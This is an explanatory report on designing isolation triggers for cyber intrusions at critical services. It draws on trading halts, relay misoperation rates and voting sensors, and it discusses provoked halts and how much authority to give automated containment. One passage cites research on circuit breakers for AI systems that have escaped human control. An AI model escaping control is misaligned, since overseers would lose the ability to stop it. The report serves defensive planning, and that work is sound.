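For a network, the reference is usually normal activity, such as the number of administrator logins in a day. A reference that updates too readily can come to treat the attack as normal. If an intruder raises the number of logins by 5% a day, each day's count is only about 21% above the average of the previous week. An alarm set at 50% above that average would never sound, though after a month logins would have more than quadrupled. The same alarm would sound on the ninth day if it used a fixed figure from before the intrusion. A sensible compromise is to let the reference update but have a person approve large changes.

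The distance between tiers matters more than their number. In 1997 the second trading halt was set only 200 points beyond the first. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., prices fell again, and at 3:30 the second halt closed the market for the day. Regulators and exchanges later agreed that a 7% fall had not justified the closure. Tiers for an intrusion should be far enough apart that staff can see whether the milder measure has worked before they take the harsher one, unless the evidence immediately meets the threshold for the higher tier.

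The length of a pause depends on who has to respond. Five seconds was enough in Chicago because most of the traders were computers, while the halts of 1988 were meant for people and lasted one or two hours. An exchange can end a halt after a fixed time because the traders have had their chance to think. An intruder won't leave just because a set time has passed, so an operator should schedule a review of the isolation rather than a fixed end to it.

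Time of day affects how much a signal means. Few people trade at night, so prices jump about for no good reason, and exchanges set wider limits. In most offices, though, an administrator login is more suspicious at three in the morning than at eleven, and cutting off the network at night disturbs fewer people, so an operator should usually have tighter triggers at night. Like the exchanges with their 2:30 p.m. exemption, a benefits department might want to make its trigger harder to set off at certain times, such as by requiring stronger evidence before isolating its payment system on the eve of a payment run, when a shutdown would do more harm. But as in 2010, an exemption can cover the hour when the operator needs the trigger.

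Finally, a trigger can act automatically or call a person. Stop Logic had to be automatic, because the last 400 contracts sold in five milliseconds. Gruetzemacher, writing about AI systems that have escaped human control, recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, because an accident stops once something breaks the chain of events. Against an adversary that adapts, he recommends deliberate, authorised escalation. An intrusion has an adversary, but at times it moves too fast for anyone to authorise a response. The choice between an automatic trigger and a person should therefore depend as much on how disruptive the measure is as on the kind of event. This fits the FBI's advice to automate core containment actions and review them afterwards.

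### Why a price is a better signal than a security alert

A trading halt responds directly to a fall in prices, and every trader can see from the same figure whether prices have fallen 7%. But a security alert is only evidence of an attack that nobody can see directly. Two security products monitoring the same network may produce different results, and both may be wrong.

Moving a price also costs money, because someone has to trade or at least risk trading, though Sarao's case shows that a determined person can still distort one. An intruder, by contrast, may be able to silence an alert for free by switching off the software that raises it. An exchange would notice at once if prices stopped arriving, but a quiet security console suggests that nothing is wrong. Operators can partly correct this by treating a silent sensor as a warning sign.

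Exchanges can check their rules against a very large number of trades, but a single operator may see one serious intrusion in ten years, which is far too little data for tuning a shutdown trigger. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law found similar problems when it considered circuit breakers for AI in warfare. A circuit breaker needs something to measure, in that case how far a conflict has escalated, and an aggressor could achieve its aims while staying below the threshold.

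Prices are imperfect signals too. In the flash crash, many firms paused because they could not tell whether the prices they saw were real. But the contrast suggests looking for network signals that are part of the harm, that few innocent events produce, and that an intruder cannot easily avoid producing.

### Signals of an intrusion

| Signal | What it may mean | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
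| The same unfamiliar login or tool appears in a second zone of the network | The intruder has broken out of the first zone | An administrator installing software |
| Unknown administrator accounts appear, or staff cannot use their own | The intruder can reach almost every machine | A password change that nobody announced |
| Somebody deletes backups or switches them off | Preparation for ransomware or destruction | Clearing old files to free space |
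| The OT receives a command from an unusual machine | Somebody may be about to damage equipment | An engineer using a spare laptop |
| Security software goes silent on several machines | The intruder has disabled it | A faulty update |
| Files become unreadable, or a ransom note appears | Damage has begun | Almost none |

Most of these signals are weak on their own. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous intrusion is under way on one day in 1,000, and that a signal appears on 80% of those days and 1% of all others. Over 100,000 days, the signal would appear on 80 of the 100 days with an intrusion and on 999 of the 99,900 days without one. When staff see the signal, the probability of an intrusion is therefore 80 / 1,079, or about 7%. In the worked example, that is high enough to justify revoking credentials and closing remote access, which broke even at about 4%, but far too low for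 a full shutdown, which broke even at 25%.

If a second signal of the same quality appears on the same day and is independent of the first, the probability of an intrusion rises to about 86%, because both would appear on 64 of the intrusion days and only about ten ordinary ones. But harmless events often set off several signals at once. A new backup system, for instance, may create administrator accounts and delete old backups in one afternoon. If the second signal accompanies one in five false appearances of the first, both appear on about 200 ordinary days and the probability is only 24%. The operator should therefore treat two signals as independent only if they come from separate monitoring systems and no single piece of maintenance could explain both.

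### A sample trigger table

The table below uses the five isolation stages of the fictitious electricity company. "Affected" machines are those where staff or software have found the intruder's tools or logins. The numbers are illustrative, and each operator would have to set its own.

| Tier | Condition | Action | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one signal that nobody can immediately explain | Block the accounts involved; stages 1 and 2 (stop remote access to the OT, from outside and from office desks) | After 4 hours; reconnect if staff find a harmless cause |
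| 2 | Two signals from separate monitoring systems within 24 hours; or three newly affected machines within 30 minutes; or ten in total; or a ransom note | Stage 3 (cut all connections between the OT and other systems) | Every 12 hours |
| 3 | An unauthorised command to the OT that an engineer has confirmed; or an affected machine among the vital systems; or staff have lost control of both administrator accounts and backups | Stages 4 and 5 (cut links to other organisations, then isolate completely), without waiting to finish the earlier stages | Daily, with no automatic reconnection |

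Tier 1 will often be set off by false alarms. With six signals that each appear on 1% of ordinary days, this would happen about 20 times a year. That is acceptable if the company only has to send a few engineers to a substation, but not if the same condition cut off the OT. Tier 2 has both a rate and a level, to catch fast and slow intruders. A confirmed command to the OT goes straight to Tier 3 because the possible loss is so large and an engineer can rule out the harmless cause with a phone call. The night version might allow two affected machines in 30 minutes instead of three.

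Other operators would keep the structure but replace the parts specific to operational technology (OT). For a benefits department, the equivalent of an unauthorised command might be a batch of changes to claimants' bank details that no staff member entered.

An operator can test a draft table against published attacks. At Colonial Pipeline, the ransom note would have triggered Tier 2, which separates the office network from the pipeline's controls but does not stop the fuel. Investigators found no evidence of intruders in the control systems, so Tier 3 would probably have been triggered only if staff had lost control of both administrator accounts and backups. Tier 3 isolates the controls but does not stop the fuel either. The pipeline would have kept running under either tier if staff could operate it with its controls cut off, which its regulator later doubted.

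The attack on an internet provider that Microsoft described is a harder test. Three neighbouring servers had web shells within 13 minutes, so Tier 2 would have fired at about that point if the monitoring software had spotted each one immediately. But the intruder had been reading subscriber records since about minute seven, and none of the six signals covers theft. An operator that mainly fears losing data also needs a trigger based on access to that data. For example, it might block any account that reads more than 500 customer records in a minute. That rule could run automatically, since a mistake would lock out only one user.

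## False halts and halts an attacker provokes

A false halt is a shutdown triggered when there was no attack, or none that justified it. Even a trigger that looks very accurate can cause far more false halts than genuine ones. The sample trigger table allows about 20 false alarms a year at its lowest tier, where a mistake sends a few engineers to a substation. Mistakes at higher tiers have much more serious consequences.

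### Why rare attacks make most halts false

Suppose software checks a trigger every hour and the trigger wrongly fires in 0.01% of the hours when there is no attack. A year has 8,760 hours, so the trigger causes about 0.88 false halts a year. Suppose also that the operator suffers one dangerous attack every ten years and that the trigger detects 90% of them, which gives 0.09 genuine halts a year. The operator would then have nearly ten false halts for each genuine one.

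Detecting more attacks would barely increase the share of halts that are genuine. A trigger that caught every attack would raise that share only to about 10%, while one with a tenth of the false alarms would raise it to about 51%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made the same point about security alerts. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day, including two intrusions that leave ten records each. If every ten records count as one event, the office has 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Several detectors tested by then were ten to 1,000 times worse than the one-in-100,000 target. Detectors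 have improved since, but networks also log far more activity, so the arithmetic still applies.

Axelsson found no experiments on how false alarms affect security staff, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. A manager who has apologised for three unnecessary shutdowns may well switch the trigger off before a real attack comes.

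The cost of a false halt depends on how quickly staff recognise it. In the worked example, a full 48-hour shutdown costs £106 million. If staff could identify a false halt and restart within four hours, it would cost £18 million. A shutdown would then be worthwhile if the trigger had about a 5% chance of being right, instead of 25%, so a trigger that was right 9% of the time would pay for itself. But showing that no intruder is present can take longer than finding one, and the European Commission needed four days to confirm a real attack.

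### Making detectors vote

Engineers who build automatic shutdowns for reactors and chemical plants have long dealt with this problem by installing several sensors and having the system stop the plant only when enough of them agree.

If the operator in the example requires two independent detectors to fire in the same hour, false halts drop to about one every 11,000 years. Both detectors fire in only 81% of attacks, but about 99.9% of halts are genuine. This result depends on the detectors making unrelated mistakes. If 1% of false alarms have a cause that sets off both, a false halt happens about every 113 years and only about 90% of halts are genuine.

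The table compares voting rules, using the same illustrative detectors. The last column assumes that a shared cause sets off every detector at once.

| Rule for halting | Attacks detected | False halts per 1,000 years, all errors independent | False halts per 1,000 years, 1% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 876 | 876 |
| Either of two | 99% | 1,752 | 1,743 |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.09 | 9 |
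| Two of three | 97% | 0.3 | 9 |
| Two of four | 99.6% | 0.5 | 9 |

Two-of-three voting is common in industrial safety systems because it misses few real emergencies and ignores a single faulty sensor. Two-of-four voting costs more but lets engineers remove one sensor for repair and still have a two-of-three vote. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors planned in Texas, describes four divisions of equipment that use two-of-four voting. Among other things, they control valves that release air pressure as part of an emergency shutdown.

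The last column hardly changes between the voting rules, because adding detectors doesn't prevent errors they all share. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tells its staff to look for shared errors in digital safety systems, where one hidden software defect can start a safety function when it isn't needed. Network monitoring is probably more prone to them, since many tools run on the same machines and read the same logs. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A trigger that treated a loss of contact with security software as a sign of attack could have fired at thousands of organisations that morning, and a second detector on the same computers would have stopped reporting too.

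The detection figures also assume that the four detectors miss attacks independently. An attacker who uses a genuine password may get past all four for the same reason, so the 99.6% detection rate is a best case.

Voting also requires a rule for detectors that stop reporting. If the operator ignores silent detectors, an intruder can disable them one by one. If silence counts as a vote to halt, one silent detector lets any of the remaining three stop the service, and false halts rise to about 2.6 a year. A reasonable compromise is to count silence as a vote only at the milder tiers.

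### How often grid relays are wrong

The relays that disconnect faulty power lines have a large record of automatic decisions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, tracks how often these relays misoperate, either by tripping when they should not or by failing to trip properly when they should. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations divided by all operations of the protection equipment.

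WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* puts the misoperation rate in western North America at 4.3% for the last quarter of 2025, or 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports that MRO, another of NERC's regional bodies, brought its rate down to nearly 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study of NERC's data, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of misoperation.

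Relays are right about 95% of the time, compared with 9% for the hourly trigger, largely because real faults are common. Lightning and falling branches cause them every day, and a fault produces a surge of current that a relay can measure directly. If real faults in the western region were 100 times rarer and the 53 errors stayed the same, more than 80% of operations would be wrong. The true share would be a little lower, because some wrong trips are responses to a real fault on a neighbouring line and would also become rarer.

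Misoperations were involved in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC recorded in 2024 and 46 of the 70 in 2023, RTO Insider reported. If engineers with a clear physical signal and decades of practice still get about one operation in 20 wrong, a new trigger for cyberattacks is unlikely to be more accurate.

### The mass of trading halts on 24 August 2015

American share prices fell sharply when markets opened on Monday 24 August 2015. The price bands set off 1,278 halts in individual securities that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) estimates the usual number at about 29 a day. More than 1,000 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, about three each (Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*).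 Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

Another safeguard, the New York Stock Exchange's practice of opening trading partly by hand on volatile days, was partly responsible. Five minutes after the start, the exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's summary. With so many stocks unopened, traders could not easily tell what many funds' holdings were worth, so the funds' prices dropped far below that value and hit the bands. Late opening cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund holding only Nasdaq-listed companies, which did not depend on the New York exchange's opening, had just as large a gap (Nadig 2015, *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*).

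Nadig also cites the finding that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. The bands apply to rises as well as falls, so they repeatedly interrupted the recovery. A security trigger can also interrupt a recovery if it treats the burst of logins and file copying during a repair as a new attack.

On the same morning, the market-wide halt did not trigger because it required a 7% fall in the S&P 500, and the published index fell only 5.2%. But the index used Friday's closing price for any stock that had not yet opened in New York. A large fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, and its holdings fell 8% when valued at current prices. A count of affected machines can be too low for the same reason if it treats machines whose sensors have not reported as healthy.

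The exchanges later addressed one cause of needless halts. When a security had no opening trade, they had set its first band around the midpoint between the opening buy and sell offers, which could be far from a sensible price. From July 2016 they used the previous closing price instead. The SEC found that halts in these securities became less likely, but that long periods when some offers lay outside the band and could not be accepted became more likely.

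### China's four-day breaker and the rush to sell

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices in 2015. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed about half an hour after it opened. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts did not stabilise the market and made prices take longer to adjust to new information.

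The levels were close together, like those that closed the American market in 1997, and low for a volatile market. "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, suggests that the breaker itself may have added to the selling. Vereckey describes their reasoning in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Investors cannot trade during a halt, even in response to news, so some sell as the threshold approaches. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the threshold closer and leads more people to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

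To test the theory, they used trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the American market was from its next halt. As the distance shrank, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. These patterns fit the theory, but bad news would also produce them without any breaker. The Chinese data are mixed. Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that sudden price jumps became more likely as a halt approached, but neither volatility nor the probability of a price fall changed.

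### The four American halts of March 2020

As the pandemic spread in March 2020, trading on the American stock market halted on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, each time because the S&P 500 had fallen 7%. The exchanges studied these halts at the SEC's request. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021) concludes that there was no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% level. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% but turned back before reaching 7%. On the four days with halts, its largest losses were between 8% and 12.2%, short of the 13% that would have triggered a second halt.

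This is weak evidence about a rush to sell before the first halt. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March the index crossed the threshold after one second. Futures had already hit their 5% overnight limit before those three halts, so much of the fall came before the stock market opened. The group was also made up of exchanges and trading firms, judging a mechanism that the exchanges run.

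Other studies looked more closely at how people traded:

| Study | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective* | Trades and quotes around the four halts | Traders held back from aggressive trading just before a halt |
| Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* | Nine halts in six countries, March 2020 | Price moves sped up before a halt, but in most cases trading volume fell |
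| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* | Stocks before and after the four halts, compared with a control group | Prices were more volatile just after reopening, but people bought more of the worst-hit stocks |

The first of these comes from the exchanges' trade association, which has an interest in the answer, but Dong and colleagues also found less trading in most cases. A rush to sell should raise trading volume. Prices can also move faster because buyers withdraw, which fits the March 2020 evidence better. The theory may still hold where the threshold is low and everyone expects the market to reach it, as in China.

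Chen told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market in March 2020 and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If so, all four were false halts. The exchanges disagree, pointing out that prices calmed down after trading resumed. Nobody can settle this, because no comparable market went through the same days without a circuit breaker.

Users and attackers may rush to act before a planned shutdown. If claimants hear that a benefits site may close, many will log in at once, and the site may fail before anyone switches it off. An intruder who sees an operator cutting connections in stages may start encrypting files early. Hammar and Stadler's model suggested that a credible response plan could deter an attacker. Such a plan could also hurry an attacker who is already inside, which is a reason to keep the intervals between stages short.

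### How an attacker can use the trigger

A provoked halt is a shutdown that an attacker causes by deliberately setting off the trigger. Similarly, many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner. Someone who wants to empty a building can set off the fire alarm.

Someone who attacks a critical service may only want to cause an outage. To stop a pipeline directly, an attacker has to reach its controls. But if the operator shuts the pipeline down whenever its office network looks compromised, the attacker only has to make that network look compromised. The intruders at Colonial Pipeline probably didn't plan to stop the fuel, but the case showed others that an attack on an office network could lead to a pipeline shutdown.

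Voting protects much better against accidental false alarms than against deliberate ones. The 99.9% figure for two detectors assumes that false alarms happen by chance, but an attacker who can set off one detector may be able to set off both. If, for illustration, an attacker tried this every two years and succeeded half the time, there would be 0.25 provoked halts a year on top of the 0.08 genuine ones, and the share of halts that are genuine would fall from about 90% to about 24%.

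An attacker can also use false alarms to make defenders less responsive. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an ordinary alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and react less. Similarly, an attacker who provokes two or three halts might lead an operator to raise the threshold for halting, then launch the real attack.

AI makes it easier to create alarming activity, and attackers will cause some of it unintentionally. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy, so a criminal who scans thousands of networks with it could set off badly designed shutdown triggers at organisations they never planned to attack. Nothing in published accounts of the autumn 2026 shutdowns suggests that anyone provoked them, but the operators have released too little about the intruders' actions to rule out provocation.

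### Defences against provoked halts

The best defence is to take the harshest measures only on evidence that is nearly as hard to produce as the harm itself. In the sample table, a ransom note leads only to Tier 2, which leaves the service running. This is sensible because anyone with access to one office computer can write a ransom note. The conditions for Tier 3, such as a confirmed unauthorised command to the OT, are much harder to bring about, and an attacker who manages one is dangerous enough to justify the isolation. The drawback is a delayed response to real intruders, who may have made considerable progress before such evidence exists.

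Broad measures also help prevent false and provoked halts. The MWCB Working Group kept the S&P 500 as its measure, rather than a single fund or futures contract, partly because a brief order imbalance in one product could trigger a halt by mistake. Moving the prices of 500 companies is much harder. Likewise, an intruder finds it harder to fake signs of attack in several separate parts of a network than in one. In August 2015, however, the S&P 500 lagged while the single fund showed the fall.

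An operator can announce that it has a shutdown plan without publishing the thresholds. This makes it harder for an attacker to provoke a shutdown, and it may also reduce any rush beforehand, because people cannot tell how close the threshold is. But outsiders then cannot check whether the thresholds are sensible, and suppliers and customers find it harder to prepare. The thresholds also tend not to stay secret, because staff need to know them, an intruder may find the document on the network, and a patient attacker can learn roughly where a threshold lies by watching which events draw a response. An operator should therefore choose thresholds that would still work if they leaked.

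Partial cuts reduce the reward for provoking a halt. In the worked example, an attacker who provokes a full shutdown causes £106 million of damage, against £30 million if the essential part keeps running. But a genuine intruder may already be in the part left on. Operators can also make partial cuts only if they have separated their systems beforehand, which is expensive.

Independent confirmation means checking an alarm through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control. An engineer can look at the pump, or a clerk can phone ten claimants whose bank details have changed. The longer each check takes, the less of the loss a shutdown can avert. An attacker can also raise many alarms at once to keep the checkers busy. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes the same dilemma mathematically. Because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector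 useless, it proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

Finally, an operator can limit how often a trigger may act without further evidence. American exchanges allow the 7% and 13% halts only once a day each, so prices that hover around a threshold can't halt the market repeatedly. A similar limit would keep someone from repeatedly shutting down a service with the same trick. But an attacker could provoke one halt to reach the limit and then begin the real attack, so after the first halt the operator should require stronger evidence instead of disabling the trigger.

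## Who gives the order, and when a machine may

Checking an alarm takes time, and so does finding someone with the authority to act on it. Operators can shorten that search by deciding in advance who may order which measure, and which measures software may take without human approval.

### How long a chain of command takes

Suppose an analyst who sees a trigger fire must phone a manager, who phones the head of operations, who phones the chief executive. If each call takes eight minutes, the order comes after 24 minutes, when the average intruder is about to reach a second machine. If e starts at 70% and halves every 30 minutes, it has fallen to 40% by then, and the break-even for the full shutdown in the worked example has risen from 25% to 44%.

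This assumes that everybody answers. If each of the three picks up a night call 70% of the time, all three answer only 34% of the time. If any one of them is allowed to decide alone and the analyst calls them all at once, somebody answers 97% of the time. The 97% is too high when something like a public holiday keeps several of them from their phones.

Colonial Pipeline shut down completely a little over an hour after finding the ransom note because a supervisor on shift could give the order. The DWP took up to a night to act. It probably spent part of that time investigating, and it has not said who gave the order or how long approval took.

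### A decision, a veto or neither

People and software can divide the work in three ways, which differ mainly in what happens when nobody answers the phone. The stages in the table are those of the fictional electricity company.

| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Suitable measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person decides | The service stays connected | Stages 4 and 5 (cutting links to other organisations, complete isolation) | Slow, and fails if the person is unreachable |
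| Software announces a cut and a person has a short time to veto it | The cut goes ahead | Stage 3 (cutting all connections between the OT and other systems) | A tired or deceived person may cancel a genuine cut |
| Software acts alone and people review it afterwards | The cut has already happened | Blocking accounts; stages 1 and 2 (stopping remote access to the OT) | Mistakes take effect before anyone sees them |

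A person must order stages 4 and 5 because they affect other organisations, but that person need not be an executive. An engineer who has just confirmed an unauthorised command to the OT should be able to order complete isolation, because they are probably the best-informed person in the company.

Software can handle stages 1 and 2 where staff are on site to take over. At an unstaffed pumping station, remote access may be the only way to correct a fault, so the operator should require a person to make the decision there.

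The value of a veto depends on how fast the attack moves. With the hourly trigger that causes 0.88 false halts and 0.09 genuine ones a year, automatically starting the smaller, £30 million shutdown would gain the operator about £9 million a year on average. A ten-minute veto would raise the average gain to about £19 million, because the operator would pay for far fewer false halts. This assumes that the person on call answers 97% of the time, recognises four in five false alarms and wrongly cancels one in ten genuine shutdowns.

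If e halves every ten minutes instead of every 30, the gain with a veto falls back to about £9 million, and in an even faster attack the automatic cut is better. The veto window should therefore be shorter than the operator's estimate of e's halving time. The full £106 million shutdown would lose about £65 million a year if automatic and £2 million with a veto, so this trigger should never start one.

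### How well automated containment works

The companies that sell automated tools publish the most flattering figures. In February 2025 CrowdStrike announced that its AI sorted alerts with over 98% accuracy, measured by how often it agreed with the company's own analysts. That is a reasonable measure for routine work, but analysts can be wrong. At 1,000 alerts a day, a 2% disagreement rate would mean 20 disagreements daily, which is too many if each one could disconnect a network.

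Outside tests are scarcer. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs staged attacks against security products. CrowdStrike reported blocking every attack it faced in the 2025 round without a false positive. MITRE does not rank the products, the companies pay to take part, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out that year. Staged attacks also show little about how often a tool would act wrongly in an ordinary month, when there is usually no attack.

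The academic tests described earlier were less favourable. The AI that isolated suspects by itself contained about half as many attacks as human reviewers did, and its two mistakes a day would add up to about 730 a year. Even the most careful of the language models tested as incident responders often raised false alarms. Neither result supports letting software stop a public service on its own.

A mistake at Microsoft in April 2025 shows how such tools can fail at many organisations at once. The company had accidentally logged some customers' login tokens in its own systems. When it cancelled the tokens as a precaution, its identity service wrongly flagged the accounts as having leaked passwords. Where organisations had set the service to block risky accounts automatically, staff were locked out on a Sunday morning. The damage was modest because blocking accounts was a mild measure that administrators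 could reverse within hours.

Attackers may also target the automatic protection. ComplexDiscovery's *The new negligence baseline*, an article for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, cites a July 2026 US government warning about Iranian-linked intruders in industrial controllers. Their changes "disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic", so equipment could become unsafe without alerting anyone.

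An intruder who takes over a containment tool could use it to shut down the service. The NCSC advises that no single system, role or person should have complete control over a critical function. By that principle, a tool that can cut remote access should have no power over the rest of the network. The operator can also cap the number of machines the tool acts on, for example at 20 an hour, after which it must call a person. The cap would slow the response to a large attack, so that person must be able to lift it immediately.

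Governments want to automate more of their cyber defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* reports that in July 2026 the NCSC announced plans for a national defence capability that uses AI agents. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), Estonian officials and security specialists argue that "four-eyes" controls, which require one human to check another, belong to a time of slower attacks. They want defenders to have legal authority "granted in advance and reviewable after the fact". Advance authority suits measures that a later review can undo, but a review cannot undo the delay to a patient's care when a hospital's laboratory is disconnected.

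### Granting authority in advance

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation initiative* calls for incident plans with "clear isolation triggers, pre-authorized authorities and communication pathways". A written authority might read: "The duty control-room manager may order stages 1 to 3 when any Tier 2 condition is met, without consulting anyone, and must tell the operations director within 30 minutes." The authority should also protect a manager who follows it in good faith from discipline if the alarm is false, so that the manager has no personal reason to wait for someone senior.

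The Canadian agency describes isolation as a last resort, for when all other defences fail. In *CI Fortify*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and partner agencies, including Canada's, advise starting the first stages much earlier, partly because cutting connections early leaves an attacker fewer ways in. A manager who has read only the Canadian advice might wait until e is close to zero. The two positions are consistent if "last resort" applies to complete isolation and the milder stages come early.

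ComplexDiscovery argues that plans should name people as well as roles, and that a shift supervisor will not order a shutdown that cuts off revenue for weeks. Colonial's supervisor did stop the pipeline, though nobody knew that morning how long it would stay closed. An operator can let the person on shift start the isolation and require an executive to decide within a few hours whether it continues. It is reasonable to leave that first order to a supervisor, because it commits the company only to hours of lost service.

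Somebody has to check the list of names whenever people change jobs. Each named person needs at least two deputies with the same authority. Outside specialists should not be among them. The NCSC's advice for chief executives, republished in Cyber Exchange's *Responding to a cyber incident*, is that the organisation makes the key decisions with advice from experts.

Cutting the network often cuts communications too, because many offices run their phones and chat over it. An intruder may also be reading the email. The operator needs mobile phones or radios that work without its own network, and a printed list of numbers kept with the printed plan. The engineers who will make the cut also need separate access to the network equipment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends managing firewalls and routers over dedicated equipment, so that staff can still control them when the main network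 is down or under an intruder's control.

The attackers at Co-op and M&S got in by impersonating staff, and an impostor could also order a shutdown or cancel one by phone. Staff who receive either order should ring back on the printed number.

### Countershift and the DWP's rehearsed plan

The FBI launched its Countershift campaign on 30 November 2026 to improve how organisations contain intrusions without interrupting essential services, Otto reports. It covers six developments, including stolen software credentials and outages that disable recovery systems. The campaign runs until 1 March and involves all 55 field offices (Sanders, 2026, *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*). One aim is earlier contact with victims, many of whom call the FBI only after the attack is over.

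An operator should therefore put the field office's number on its printed list and call as soon as it suspects an intrusion, but it should not wait for the FBI's opinion before acting on a trigger.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) referred to "well-rehearsed plans" in the answer published by UK Parliament, but this is only weak evidence for the value of preparation. The department is describing its own conduct, and has not said what it rehearsed, how recently, or whether the person who gave the order had authority in advance. Its published standard for security incidents, first issued in 2017, does include annual testing of the incident plan, and mentions powering machines down and removing them from the network. The best sign of preparation is the notice it published the morning after it detected the attack, which promised that regular payments would go out as normal. Somebody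 must have known by then that the payments did not depend on the services that had gone offline.

### Negligence and the duty to keep running

An operator can be sued for shutting down or for staying on. In common-law countries such as the US and the UK, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, under which a defendant is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The break-even rule has the same form, with C as the cost and p × e × L as the expected harm averted.

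In the worked example, an operator that was 30% sure of an intrusion and did nothing would look careless, because a full shutdown would have cost £106 million and saved £126 million on average. An operator that had already revoked credentials and closed remote access would have a good defence for stopping there, because going on to a full shutdown would have cost another £96 million and saved only another £54 million. Courts rarely make such calculations, and juries usually have to decide what a reasonable person would have done, knowing how the attack ended.

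Official guidance may influence that judgement without being law. *CI Fortify* states that it is voluntary and that "must" in its text means best practice. But ComplexDiscovery quotes the law firm Crowell & Moring, which told clients in May that the American programme sets a baseline "that will be difficult to ignore post-incident". No court or regulator has yet adopted it as a standard of negligence. The article compares it with the US government's voluntary cybersecurity framework, which lawyers now routinely cite when they argue over whether a company took reasonable care. In Britain, the law firm Alston & Bird reads the NCSC's guidance on connecting OT as a signal of what the agency considers good practice. Law firms gain clients from such warnings, but the reasoning is sound, because a claimant's lawyer will ask why an operator ignored detailed advice from several governments.

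Shutdown plans can also become evidence in a lawsuit. American claimants can demand relevant documents, including trigger tables and exercise reports, and ordinary working records do not become confidential just because a lawyer later reviews them. If a company set a trigger and ignored it, those records would support the case against it. The company would probably be worse off with no plan, because the lack of one would also come out. The best protection is a short note, written at the time, of what staff knew and why they acted or waited.

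Other duties favour keeping services running. Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to limit the effects of incidents "with a view to ensuring the continuity of those services". American hospitals with emergency departments must examine anyone who comes in seeking emergency care, whether or not their computers work. US pipeline rules issued after the Colonial shutdown require operators to separate their networks so that the OT can keep running if the office systems are compromised. Such rules generally leave room for a shutdown that protects the service in the longer run, but an operator may have broken them if it stops everything because it never separated its systems.

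Lawyers should check the wording of contracts before an attack, because a clause that excuses a supplier for events beyond its control may not cover a shutdown the supplier chose. The NCSC also advises operators to check what their own suppliers have agreed to, such as whether a maintenance company that normally works remotely must send somebody to the site.

It is hard to tell how often people sue over a shutdown itself. American Water, the largest US water utility, disconnected customer-facing systems after an intrusion in October 2024. Class actions followed within weeks, but they concerned the alleged exposure of personal data.

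### What governments can order

Private companies run most critical infrastructure in the United States, and they are mostly not required to cooperate with the government during an attack. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* lists some federal regulations, contracts and national emergency powers as exceptions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency coordinates the response but has no clear authority to direct other government bodies. CSIS recommends a physical operations centre where officials can meet if digital communications fail.

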